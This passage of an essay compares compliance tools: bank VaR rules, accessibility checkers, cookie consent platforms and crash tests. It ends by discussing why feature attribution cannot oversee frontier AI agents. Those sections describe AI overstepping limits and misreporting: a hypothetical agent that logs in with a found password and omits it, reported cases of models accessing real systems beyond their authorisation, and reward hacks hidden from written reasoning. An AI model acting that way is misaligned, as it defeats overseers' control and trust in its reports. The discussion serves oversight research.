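In the yellow zone, the bank generally had to hold the extra capital unless it could show that its model was sound. In the red zone, the increase was almost automatic, and the supervisor could ban the model if the problems were severe.

The Committee published the test with its error rates. An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of producing five or more exceptions through bad luck. A model that covers only 98% of days, and so produces twice as many exceptions as it should, stays in the green zone 43.9% of the time. The Committee decided that a limited test with clear consequences was still better than relying on judgement alone.

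### What the number leaves out

Two portfolios can each have a one-day VaR of $2 million even if, on the worst 1% of days, portfolio A loses $3 million and portfolio B loses $50 million. Portfolio A might hold ordinary shares, while portfolio B might have sold other investors protection against a crash, earning a small, steady income until one comes.

The rule requires about $19 million of capital for each portfolio ($2 million × 3.16 × 3). That easily covers a bad day for portfolio A, but portfolio B's loss on its first bad day exceeds it by $31 million. The backtest does not distinguish the portfolios either, because each averages 2.5 exceptions a year. The Committee told supervisors to worry more about losses far above the VaR, but the zones depend only on the number of exceptions. At least until the crash, a trader with a $2 million VaR limit therefore has a reason to prefer portfolio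 B.

People pointed out such problems early. In 1995 the risk consultant Tanya Beder applied eight common versions of VaR to the same portfolios and got results that differed by a factor of more than 14. In 2001 economists at the London School of Economics warned the Committee that banks with similar models would all try to sell when measured risk rose, making a fall in prices worse.

The Thai baht is a simpler example. Before Thailand devalued it in 1997, its volatility was only 2–3%, so a VaR model that relied on its history showed little risk. GlobalCapital's *VAR* argues that this estimate was unreasonable, since Mexico had already shown that a government could devalue suddenly. A risk manager could have set limits for that possibility, but the model had no devaluation in its data.

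In 1996 the Committee itself noted that banks had provided little evidence that their models captured *specific risk* for debt securities. Specific risk is the risk that one company's bond or share loses value for reasons particular to that company. The Committee let banks model this risk, but the resulting charge could not fall below half of what the standard formula required. It also said it would reconsider if the industry produced a reasonable method.

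The Basel Committee soon removed the floor. The publication record for its *Amendment to the capital accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) lists a modification in September 1997, and Open Risk Manual's *BCBS 24 A* describes the text that removed the floor. The Committee had set this binding limit in response to a documented weakness, then dropped it ten years before banks suffered enormous losses on debt securities.

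### The losses of 2007 and the slow repair

The Swiss bank UBS told its shareholders in 2008 that it had lost $18.7 billion the previous year on positions linked to American home loans. It also reported 29 backtesting exceptions for 2007, nearly three times the number that puts a model in the red zone.

Many of the losses came from the top-rated slices of bundled mortgages. UBS had bought protection against the first 2–4% of losses on some of these slices, and then treated them as fully hedged in its risk reports. Nothing in past prices suggested that losses could exceed that protection. Like portfolio B, these positions earned a little in most months and lost a great deal in a few.

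The backtest detected the failure, but only after the losses had occurred. A bank with ten exceptions has already lost more than its VaR on ten days. The red-zone penalty then raises its multiplier only from three to four, which is a modest correction for a model that missed a loss many times larger than its VaR.

In July 2009 the Committee added *stressed VaR*, which a bank calculates from a year of severe market turmoil and adds to the ordinary figure. If the $100 million position had a volatility of 3% in the stressed year, its stressed requirement would be $66.3 million, and the total would rise from $22.1 million to $88.4 million. Stressed VaR deals with the problem of calm years but still ignores the size of losses beyond the 99% point. If crash days make up less than 1% of the stressed year, portfolio B can look as safe as before.

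The Committee fixed that in January 2016, twenty years after the original amendment, by replacing VaR in the capital calculation with *expected shortfall*, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. For normally distributed prices, expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 2.33 for 99% VaR, so the figure for the $100 million position hardly changes. But the new measure distinguishes the two portfolios. If each loses just under $2 million on the next-worst 1.5% of days, expected shortfall is about $2.4 million for A and $21.2 million for B.

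A risk columnist, in DMRRA's *Risk Magazine Articles*, called the change to expected shortfall "wrongheaded and potentially dangerous", although he later saw a possible silver lining. One common objection is that expected shortfall depends most on rare, very large losses, about which a bank has the least data. It is also harder to backtest than VaR, which can be checked by counting how often losses exceed it, because checking an average of rare losses takes many of them. The Committee kept VaR for backtesting, so banks still use it to check models whose capital depends on expected shortfall.

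### The case for VaR

VaR's defenders can fairly argue that even a poor estimate of a bank's total market risk was more useful than what came before. The 1988 capital rules did not address market risk, and each trading desk inside a bank had its own measures, so managers could not add an oil trader's figure to a currency trader's. VaR gave them one number for the whole bank, which they could limit and compare with results the next day.

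The Committee listed the weaknesses in the same paper that announced the rule. The multiplier of three made banks hold extra capital to allow for them, even if managers were unaware of the risk of extreme price moves. UBS's losses also came in large part from its model's inputs, especially the assumption that a thin layer of protection made a position safe. A different formula using the same assumption might have missed the losses too.

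This defence is convincing for ordinary trading in liquid markets, where prices are plentiful and a bank can sell within days. It is much weaker for complex mortgage securities, because banks had few real prices for them and little experience of a national fall in house prices. Banks applied the same measure to both because the capital rules allowed it and it produced a single number.

### What carries over to explanation tools

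The Committee's 1994 exercise is worth copying. A supervisor could give fifteen banks the same credit model and the same refused applicants, ask each for its SHAP values, and compare the results. Blattner and colleagues did something close to this with software vendors. Some of the differences would probably come from the banks' choices of baseline, as some of the differences in VaR came from the length of price history. The supervisor could then decide whether to require a common baseline.

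The multiplier is another useful precedent because it made the rule account for the tool's known limits. A supervisor could do the same for SHAP by placing an additional fixed requirement, such as the stricter capital floor described earlier, on banks that rely on post hoc explanations.

Banks had more reason to game VaR than they have to game SHAP. A lower VaR directly reduced the capital a bank had to hold, so the bank gained from every optimistic assumption. A SHAP chart doesn't change how much capital a bank must hold. A bank may still want a chart that keeps an examiner from asking more questions, but it gains nothing by improving the chart beyond that point.

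The greatest difference is that a bank could check its VaR at the end of each trading day against what it had actually gained or lost. An attribution can't be checked this way because there is no true set of reasons to compare it with. If a borrower with a predicted default risk of 31% defaults, the bank learns a little about the prediction, but nothing about whether her debts really contributed 11 of the 31 percentage points.

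Indirect tests are the nearest substitute for a backtest. A bank could regularly count how many of its explanations fail the nearest-neighbour test, and its supervisor could set zones for the result, with a penalty for the worst zone. No rule currently requires this. UBS's backtest recorded the dates of 29 days on which its model failed, but a bank could file misleading SHAP charts for a year without any record of the problem.

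## Web accessibility, cookie consent and crash tests: three other standardised fields

Accessibility checkers resemble explanation toolkits in that many are free, anyone can run them, and a firm can file the result as evidence that it meets a standard. A bank can compare its value at risk with the day's losses, but the owner of a website may never find out that a checker has missed something, because a blind customer who cannot use the checkout page may simply leave.

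### What accessibility checkers miss

The standard is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium, an international forum. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, explains them in *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc. and accessiBe Ltd*, its complaint against a software company. The guidelines consist of testable criteria at three levels: A, AA and AAA. Accessibility rules most often require AA, which a website reaches only if it meets every relevant A and AA criterion.

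One of the criteria requires a text description for each image, so that screen-reader software can read it aloud to blind visitors. A simple checker can detect a missing description but not a poor one, such as "gluten-free item" for a picture of a filet mignon, an example the FTC found on a real website.

The Government Digital Service, which sets standards for British government websites, measured how much automated accessibility checkers miss. Its staff built a page with 142 deliberate barriers and ran 13 checkers on it. *How do automated accessibility checkers compare?* reports that the best checker, a paid product called SortSite, found 40% of the barriers, the best free one found 31%, and the worst found 13%. Some checkers also flagged possible problems for a person to look at, and counting those raised the top score to 50%.

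A developer who fixed everything SortSite found would still have about 85 barriers on the page. Running all the checkers would help, but *What we found* (2017) reports that together they picked up only 71% of the barriers.

These percentages may not hold for an ordinary website. The team chose barriers it kept seeing on government services, and the score gives a common fault the same weight as a rare one. The results also date from 2018, and a current AI model could probably judge an image description much better than those checkers. But the Department for Education still warns in *Accessibility tools and testing*, last reviewed in August 2026, that tools cannot identify every issue. It recommends testing with people who have different access needs.

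The team told the WebAIM mailing list that it ran the test because some government teams were relying on checkers too much and "skipping manual testing entirely". Those teams stopped once a free tool had given them a clear result, without anyone having sold them a false promise of compliance.

According to *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps 2020-2021*, British officials checked websites with Axe, a free tool that had found 29% of the planted barriers, and then tested by hand for common problems that software was likely to miss. For example, they moved through each page using only the keyboard. They accepted the tool's output as evidence but did not treat it as sufficient, and a bank examiner could treat a SHAP chart the same way.

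### A widget that promised compliance

The company in the FTC's complaint, accessiBe, went further than the makers of checkers by selling a plug-in that was supposed to repair a website automatically. It began selling the plug-in, accessWidget, in 2019. It advertised that one line of code would meet 30% of the WCAG requirements immediately and that AI would meet the other 70% within 48 hours. The standard plan cost $490 a year.

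The FTC alleged that many websites with the widget still failed basic criteria. On one mortgage calculator, a screen reader read out "text" where a sighted visitor saw a down payment of 20%. On some reservation forms, keyboard users could not leave one month of the calendar. When accessiBe's own testers checked websites by hand, they found errors on nearly all of them. The company had also paid $1,900 for a favourable article that appeared to be an independent review.

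In April 2025, the FTC finalised an order requiring accessiBe to pay $1 million and barring it from claiming without evidence that its automated products make any website compliant. According to Mondaq's *Federal Trade Commission Orders accessiBe to Pay $1M for Misleading Claims*, the order lasts twenty years and requires annual compliance reports. Because accessiBe settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

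The payment equals one year's standard fee from about 2,000 customers, and accessiBe claimed more than 167,000 on its home page. The order may still discourage other vendors, because it makes them responsible for having evidence before they promise compliance. It did not require anyone to repair the websites.

A company that advertised a SHAP product as making any lender's refusal notices lawful could face a case like accessiBe's. Amazon's more cautious wording for its own explanation service would be harder to attack. The free SHAP library is even less comparable, because a bank that downloads it and decides that a chart is enough has made that mistake without any seller's claim. Advertising law can do little about this, so examiners need to ask for more than the chart.

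### How consent platforms interpreted the GDPR

European websites need consent before they place most tracking cookies, and the GDPR requires that consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Many website owners buy or download a *consent management platform*, ready-made software that shows the pop-up and records the visitor's answer. They also choose an interpretation of the law when they choose the platform's settings.

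Platforms and advertisers need a common format for those answers. IAB Europe, an online advertising trade association, supplied one in its Transparency and Consent Framework. Data Protection Report's *Belgian DPA fines IAB Europe over its consent framework's GDPR violations* (2022) describes the framework's main aim as helping publishers, advertisers and platforms meet the GDPR and the related cookie rules. If a visitor refuses personalised advertisements but allows audience measurement, the platform codes both answers in a string of characters. The companies bidding to show her an advertisement receive the string and are supposed to obey it.

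Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, checked what visitors were actually shown. In September 2019 they scanned the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK and collected the designs of 680 pop-ups from the five leading platforms. They applied three minimum conditions based on European law:

- The visitor has to do something that clearly signals consent, such as clicking a button.
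- Rejecting everything takes no more clicks than accepting everything.
- No optional box is already ticked.

Only 11.8% of the websites met all three. About a third treated something like scrolling, or merely visiting the page, as consent. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere, and 56.2% pre-ticked optional boxes. True compliance was probably lower, because the researchers did not check whether the text was clear or whether one button was more prominent than the other.

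*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites a similar finding from a manual inspection of consent notices on 300 news websites. The notices on 297 of them used *dark patterns*, which are designs that steer people towards a particular choice.

Both the owners' settings and the platforms' designs affected whether a website broke the law. The software did not force owners to break it, since four of the five platforms appeared on at least one website that met the three conditions. But QuantCast, which never treated scrolling or visiting as consent, supplied 73 of the 80 websites that passed, while none of the 83 that used Crownpeak passed. Nouwens and colleagues suggested that regulators require platform vendors to offer only lawful designs. Having so few tools is an advantage here, because a regulator could correct thousands of websites by dealing with a handful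 of companies. Similarly, a better default baseline in the SHAP library, or a warning printed on its charts, would reach many banks at once.

### How the layout changed people's answers

Nouwens and colleagues also tested whether pop-up layout affected people's choices by giving 40 people in the United States a browser extension that showed eight designs during their normal browsing. Moving the "reject all" button from the first page to another page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. Showing more detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

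The participants were mostly young, educated and recruited through a university, so the exact figures may not apply to Europeans. The direction of the effect is better supported, because *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* describes other experiments, with more than 80,000 users, in which highlighted and preselected options also had a relatively large influence.

The participants never went beyond the first page of the pop-up in 93.1% of cases. If people who read model files behave similarly, neither a vendor's warning on a separate web page nor an annex to a technical standard will have much effect. A warning next to the SHAP values would be more likely to work.

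Consent records can also be wrong. Nouwens and colleagues cite a study of 1,426 websites in which 12.3% sent a consent signal before the visitor had chosen anything. They also mention that QuantCast reported a consent rate above 90% across a billion requests. An auditor who looked only at such records would see overwhelming agreement, but not how many people had struggled to find the reject button. A consent record can misrepresent the visitor's choice, much as a SHAP chart can misrepresent a model. The difference is that a researcher can check the consent record by visiting the website, clicking "reject" and seeing what the site sends.

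### Seven years of complaints and rulings

The Belgian Data Protection Authority began receiving complaints about IAB Europe's framework in 2019. In *The BE DPA to restore order to the online advertising industry* (2022), the authority announced that the framework broke the GDPR in several ways. The pop-ups were too vague for people to understand what would happen to their data, and IAB Europe had no legal basis for handling the consent strings. The authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 and gave it two months to present a plan for correcting the framework. Most of the other European data protection authorities had approved the decision.

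IAB Europe appealed, arguing that it only wrote the rules and did not control anyone's data. The Belgian court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024) that a consent string is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier, such as the IP address of the visitor's device. It also held that a trade association that sets binding rules for the strings, and influences their use for its own purposes, can share legal responsibility for them even if it never sees the data. That responsibility does not automatically extend to what advertisers do afterwards.

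In May 2025 the Belgian court annulled the authority's decision on procedural grounds but confirmed the breaches and the fine, as the authority reported in *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025). The court also agreed with IAB Europe that it was not responsible for the later advertising auctions. Tar (2025) reported in *Belgian ruling on IAB Europe’s adtech consent framework divides opinion* that both sides claimed victory and that people still disagreed about whether the framework itself was illegal.

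In January 2026, almost seven years after the complaints began, the court annulled the authority's approval of the plan for correcting the framework. IAB Europe (2026) said that the plan had covered matters outside its responsibility and that the authority now had to make a new decision.

The framework did change in the meantime. In *CJEU Judgement of 7 March 2024 in TCF Case* (2024), IAB Europe says that version 2.2 gave visitors more information about their data and responded to regulators' concerns about companies that personalised advertising without asking for consent. Regulators also acted against individual companies, and *Cookiescanner* (2023) mentions a €150 million fine for Google, whose pop-up had hidden the option to refuse behind another button. That fine was 600 times IAB Europe's and concerned a design that any visitor could see.

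IAB Europe warned that the European ruling could discourage organisations from writing standards, since any of them might become liable for how others handle data. The concern is reasonable, but the ruling depends on the association's binding rules and its influence, for its own purposes, over how data is handled. SHAP comes with no such rules for banks, so the ruling gives little reason to hold its developers responsible for a bank's misleading chart. A trade body that required its members to produce explanations in a set way would face a greater risk of liability.

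In November 2025, the European Commission proposed putting the layout into the law itself. Visitors would be able to refuse with one click, and the website could not ask again for six months. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Parliament and the member states had not begun negotiating the final text by October 2026. The proposal is separate from the regulation that postponed the AI Act's duties, though the Commission published the two together.

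### A crash test that changed when cars began to pass it

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, began testing cars in frontal crashes in 1995. In its original test, 40% of the car's front struck a barrier. IIHS credits the test with encouraging stronger structures, crumple zones, and better airbags and seat belts. In a head-on crash between similar vehicles, the driver of a model rated good was 46% less likely to die than the driver of one rated poor. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) had earlier found a clear trend in the same direction, though it did not hold equally for every group of vehicles.

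By 2012 virtually all vehicles earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). The test could no longer help buyers choose between new cars, and it gave manufacturers little reason to improve them. Yet frontal crashes still killed more than 10,000 people a year in the United States, the institute's president, Adrian Lund, said in InvestorPlace's *Luxury Cars Don’t Score So Hot on New Frontal Crash Test*.

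IIHS looked at the crashes that were still killing people. Nearly a quarter of frontal crashes that seriously injured or killed someone in the front seats were *small overlap* crashes, in which only the corner of the car hits something, such as a tree or an oncoming vehicle. Collision Repair's *Small Overlap, Big Difference* explains that these are so dangerous because the impact misses the frame rail, a long beam that helps absorb a frontal crash, and leaves the cabin and other structures to manage most of the energy.

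The institute therefore added a test in which 25% of the car's front end, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour (Claims Journal, 2012). Of the first 11 cars tested, all midsize luxury or near-luxury models, only three did acceptably. Insurance Journal (2012) printed each car's rating. The Acura TL and Volvo S60 were rated good and the Infiniti G acceptable. Four cars were marginal, including the Acura TSX and BMW 3 Series, and four were poor, including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and Audi A4. Acura's two models were rated differently, so even a buyer who trusted the brand needed to see the individual results.

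Manufacturers had a commercial reason to respond, because IIHS planned to count the new test towards its "Top Safety Pick" award. Lund expected most cars to need redesigning, according to Michigan Public's *New crash test means getting IIHS "top safety pick" a lot harder* (2012). Manufacturers now needed a cabin that would keep its shape when the force bypassed the structures that had absorbed the older test's wider impact.

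The redesigned cars appear to have saved lives. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* compared driver deaths in frontal crashes, allowing for age, sex, and the type and weight of the vehicle. Drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones, compared with 11% for acceptable vehicles and 5% for marginal ones, though the 5% difference was not statistically significant. The effect is smaller than the 46% for the original test, but it covers all frontal crashes, most of which are not small overlap crashes.

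IIHS was checking its own test, and people who buy safer cars may also drive more carefully. The comparison also cannot show how many improvements manufacturers would have made anyway. Even so, a count of deaths is much stronger evidence than a count of good ratings. The test also struck only the driver's side, so a manufacturer could have earned a good rating by strengthening that side alone.

The institute has since raised its standards again. In *Few midsize cars excel in updated side crash test* (2022), it reported that only three of seven midsize cars earned good or acceptable ratings in a revised side test. It also replaced the original frontal test with one that takes account of rear passengers.

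A similar body for explanation tools could use planted faults to test each vendor's product and publish the results by name. Once most tools passed, it would plant a different kind of fault. Vendors volunteered for Blattner and colleagues, who kept the results anonymous, but they might not volunteer for a test that names them. IIHS didn't need volunteers because it could buy the cars, and the new body might likewise start with free libraries and products that anyone can license.

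### Four fields compared

| Field | Who wrote the tool? | Could anyone check its result against harm? | Who could change the test? | How long did correction take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank risk | J.P. Morgan and other banks | Yes, against each day's trading losses | The Basel Committee | 20 years, from the 1996 rule to expected shortfall in 2016 |
| Web accessibility | Software companies and volunteers, using a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium | Yes, by watching disabled people use the website, but a checker does not do this | The makers of each checker; the FTC could only stop false claims | About 6 years, from accessWidget's launch to the FTC's order; checkers still miss barriers |
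| Cookie consent | IAB Europe and the consent platforms | Partly; researchers could test layouts and signals, but not easily measure the harm to visitors | IAB Europe and the platforms, under pressure from regulators and courts | Unfinished in January 2026, almost 7 years after the first complaints |
| Crash tests | IIHS | Yes, against deaths and injuries on the road | IIHS | 17 years, from the 1995 test to the small overlap test |

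The crash test is the success among the four, but it took almost as long to change as the bank rule. For much of those 17 years, the original crash test was still pushing manufacturers to build safer cars, whereas VaR's known weaknesses stayed in the bank rule while banks built up their mortgage positions. The final column measures only how long each change took, so it can't be used to compare the damage the delays did.

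Being able to check a tool against harm was evidently not enough. The VaR backtest ignored the size of losses, while IIHS studied the deaths its test had failed to prevent and based its next test on them. IIHS could also act without the carmakers' agreement. Its insurers stood to gain financially from fewer injuries, whereas banks stood to gain from a lower VaR and advertisers from a higher consent rate.

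SHAP is hard to place in this table. Independent researchers wrote it, which is in its favour, and anyone can change its free code. But nobody can count the harm from misleading explanations the way IIHS counts deaths, and no single body decides what test an explanation has to pass. In both respects, SHAP is closer to cookie consent than to crash testing.

Each of these four fields is well documented and has a ready-made tool or test that firms use to show they have met a standard. Bank risk, accessibility and cookie consent are well known partly because something went wrong, while crash tests are included for contrast. Fields in which a shared tool has worked well for decades are easy to overlook because they attract fewer lawsuits and studies. The four fields are therefore not a random sample, and a regulator cannot use the three failures among them to estimate how often standard tools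 mislead people.

Four cases are also too few to show which difference mattered most. Crash testing had an independent tester, a countable harm and published results for every car model, so any of these could explain its success. A better comparison would hold most of them constant. For example, two countries could apply the same accessibility standard, but one would accept a clean result from an automated checker while the other would also require a test by disabled users. After a few years, researchers could ask blind people in both countries to book a train ticket and count how many succeeded.

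## Why feature attribution does not answer the main questions about frontier models

IIHS designed its small overlap test by studying the crashes that were still killing people. The overseer of a frontier model can start the same way, by listing the harms the model could cause and asking whether a SHAP chart would reveal each one.

A bank's credit model returns one number for each applicant, while a frontier model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. As an agent, it can also run commands for hours, using each result to choose the next command.

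### What an overseer needs to know

Four questions matter most:

1. Which dangerous tasks can the model do, such as breaking into a computer network?
2. Does it behave the same way when it believes that it is being tested?
3. Does it stay within its authorised task over hours of work?
4. Does it report its own actions truthfully?

Developers already investigate versions of all four. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), about one of the company's frontier models, has sections on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, and harmful manipulation. Other sections cover loss of control, cheating and overreach, and whether the model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms in them.

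The table sets each question beside what a feature attribution returns, which is always one output split among its inputs.

| Question | Evidence that would help | What a feature attribution shows |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tasks | Skilled testers' attempts to get the model to do them | Which words influenced an answer the model has already given |
| Behaviour in tests | The model's behaviour with and without signs of a test | Which words in one prompt influenced one answer |
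| Authorised task | A full record of the model's actions, checked against its permissions | Which earlier text influenced one step |
| Truthful reports | The model's report, checked against that record | Which earlier text influenced one part of the report |

An attribution could give a clue to the second question. If the phrase "this is an exercise" received a large share of the attribution whenever the model refused a harmful request, a tester would have good reason to delete the phrase and run the request again. But the second run would answer the question, and she could have done it without the attribution.

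### One chart for one step in four hundred

Suppose a bank asks an agent to match a month of supplier invoices against payments, and the agent takes 400 steps. At step 212, the payments database denies it access. The agent finds a manager's password in a shared folder, logs in with it and carries on. At the end, it reports that all the invoices match but does not mention using the manager's password.

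SHAP needs a single number to divide up, such as the probability the model gave to the next token. An agent that writes 150 tokens at each of 400 steps produces 60,000 such numbers. Explaining them all with Kernel SHAP, testing 1,024 groups of input features for each, would take about 61 million runs of the model.

Even with all 60,000 charts, the overseer would have to know which ones to read. The charts for the login command might show that the words "access denied" and the contents of the shared folder made the command more likely. That would be accurate but not much help, because the step was wrong under the bank's rules on who may use the manager's password, and an attribution can't assign a share to a rule the agent never read.

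The charts might also miss the original cause. By step 212, the agent's input includes its own earlier notes, so much of the attribution could go to a plan it wrote at step 180. Finding out why it wrote that plan would take another set of charts.

Someone who read the record of the agent's commands would not need an explanation tool to see the login. But a company running many agents has far more records than its staff can read.

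### Unauthorised actions in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran into this problem of scale. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

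A search of about 141,000 transcripts found the first three cases. It left out some transcripts involving internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth case among those. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other cases as serious. A person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed nearly 400 working years, so Anthropic had little choice but to automate the review. But Claude belongs to the same family of models as the agents under investigation and may have shared their blind spots.

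In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. This time the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

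Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less serious behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

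Other developers have had similar trouble. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that agents with permission only to read the internet made about 18,000 posts on a German website and shared answers to their task. OpenAI has since acknowledged the incident.

These reports establish that agents sometimes leave their authorised task, but they don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. The British test set the model a hacking task with its cyber safeguards switched off, so its result of 9 in 43 can't be used to predict what an agent would do with a bank's invoices. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, though that would give it more reason to play down incidents than to invent them.

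Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the July and August incidents on poor operational security and on two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. An investigator can recognise either fault by following what the model did and how it justified each step. Neither would show up in a feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to a single output token.

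### The charge of "compliance theater"

The best-known kind of criticism is narrower and concerns whether a toolkit can explain one financial decision by a language model. In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that current methods cannot do this well enough to satisfy regulators. They examined six regulatory frameworks: the EU's AI Act, and the requirements or guidance of American regulators, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank for International Settlements, and the monetary authorities of Singapore and Hong Kong.

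Two of the main reasons Guo and colleagues give are familiar from credit models. Exact SHAP takes too much computation, which for language models doubles with each extra token, and LIME is unstable. They add that models' written explanations of their own answers are often unfaithful. They call the present situation "regulatory compliance theater" and want either fundamental advances in explaining language models or limits on deployment that match what current methods can do.

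The amount of computation needed rules out exact feature attribution on long texts, but not approximations. A loan file of 300 tokens has 2<sup>300</sup> possible groups of tokens, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros, and nobody could run a model on all of them. But testing every group of inputs is also impractical for an ordinary credit model, so Kernel SHAP tests a sample, and it could sample groups of tokens in the same way. An analyst could also treat each sentence of the loan file as a single input. A file with 12 sentences has 4,096 groups, which would take about 68 minutes at one second per run. The result might show that the sentence about missed payments mattered most, though not which word in it.

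*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) applied Shapley values to language models that read financial text and found that the explanations could be consistent with financial reasoning. This suggests the method is usable in practice, but it is weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, since a misleading explanation can also look plausible.

Guo and colleagues may also overstate how many people are affected. They cite the 72% of British financial firms that use AI and the more than $5 trillion that American consumers owe, but neither figure is specific to language models. *LLMs in finance* (2025), a report involving the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, drew on a workshop with 38 technology and finance experts. It describes firms using language models to analyse and write text and, increasingly, to deal with customers. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written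 that high-stakes financial applications often avoid AI altogether because it is so opaque. Lenders probably still assess many of the borrowers they refuse with a scorecard or a tree-based model, which SHAP handles much better than language models.

The six frameworks also differ in legal force. The AI Act's duties on credit scoring do not apply until December 2027, and the Bank for International Settlements does not regulate lenders. Guo and colleagues would need evidence that regulators accept these explanations without checking them to show that compliance is theatre. The enforcement cases they discuss, in credit, trading and financial advice, may be evidence against that claim, since a regulator that takes action has evidently not accepted everything the firm told it.

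Their argument is strongest for a lender that uses a language model to refuse applicants. American law requires the lender to give accurate reasons, but the lender may have no reliable way to find them.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) argues that explanations have a limit that faster computers could not remove. It measures a model's complexity as roughly the length of the shortest program that reproduces its behaviour, and uses this to show that any explanation much simpler than a complex model must contain substantial error. The intuition is that there are vastly more possible models than possible one-page explanations, so many models that behave differently would have to share the same page, which cannot be exactly right about all of them.

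By this argument, a regulator who demands "full explainability" without stating how much error is acceptable is asking for something impossible. The problem is worst for global explanations, though a short explanation of one decision may still be accurate.

A refused applicant may also want to contest the decision. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that anyone who challenges a SHAP or LIME explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. But the applicant can ask the bank to correct any errors in her record and rerun the model.

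Researchers have no agreed way to settle such disputes. *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026) describes another ICML paper, in which Srinivas and his colleagues used a language model to survey research at three leading conferences. Most of the accepted papers on explainability proposed new methods, and very few dealt with applications, evaluations or definitions. Despite thousands of papers, the field has not agreed on a definition of feature attribution.

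The amount of compute SHAP needs matters even less for the four questions about frontier models. If exact, token-level SHAP took negligible compute, it might give a refused applicant a better list of reasons, but it would barely help the overseer of the invoice agent.

### What models leave out of their written reasoning

Many frontier models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. Reading it is a more promising substitute for feature attribution. If the invoice agent wrote "the manager's password is in the shared folder, so I'll use that" just before step 212, the overseer would learn far more from that sentence than from an attribution.

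Guo and colleagues cite two older results against relying on models' own explanations. In the first, from 2023, researchers gave models a cue that biased their answers, such as a hint towards a wrong option. Only 1 of 426 explanations for the biased answers acknowledged the cue. In the second, from 2025, models learned to exploit *reward hacks*, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task, and mentioned this less than 2% of the time. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies.

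The 2026 evidence is more mixed. In October, Google reported on a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The model left 11.2% of its reward hacks unmentioned at the start of training and 36.4% by the end, according to Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

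Language associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. An overseer who counted only suspicious phrases in the reasoning would have concluded that training was working.

Google also had a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence in the other run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

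This was one small run, and even at the end the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so reading its reasoning would have caught most of them. But an overseer can't tell from the reasoning alone what proportion of hacks it omits, and a training mistake she may not know about can more than triple that proportion.

Newer models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The Mythos 5.2 finding is about ability and does not show that the model conceals anything, but it makes a short, innocent-looking chain of thought weaker evidence than it used to be.

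Developers can release a model before tests for such abilities exist. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew about this ability when Google released the model, because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity, which might reveal what its written reasoning leaves out. Amodei once hoped that looking inside models would let developers systematically block all *jailbreaks*, the prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, and establish what dangerous knowledge a model has. That would answer much of the first of the four questions.

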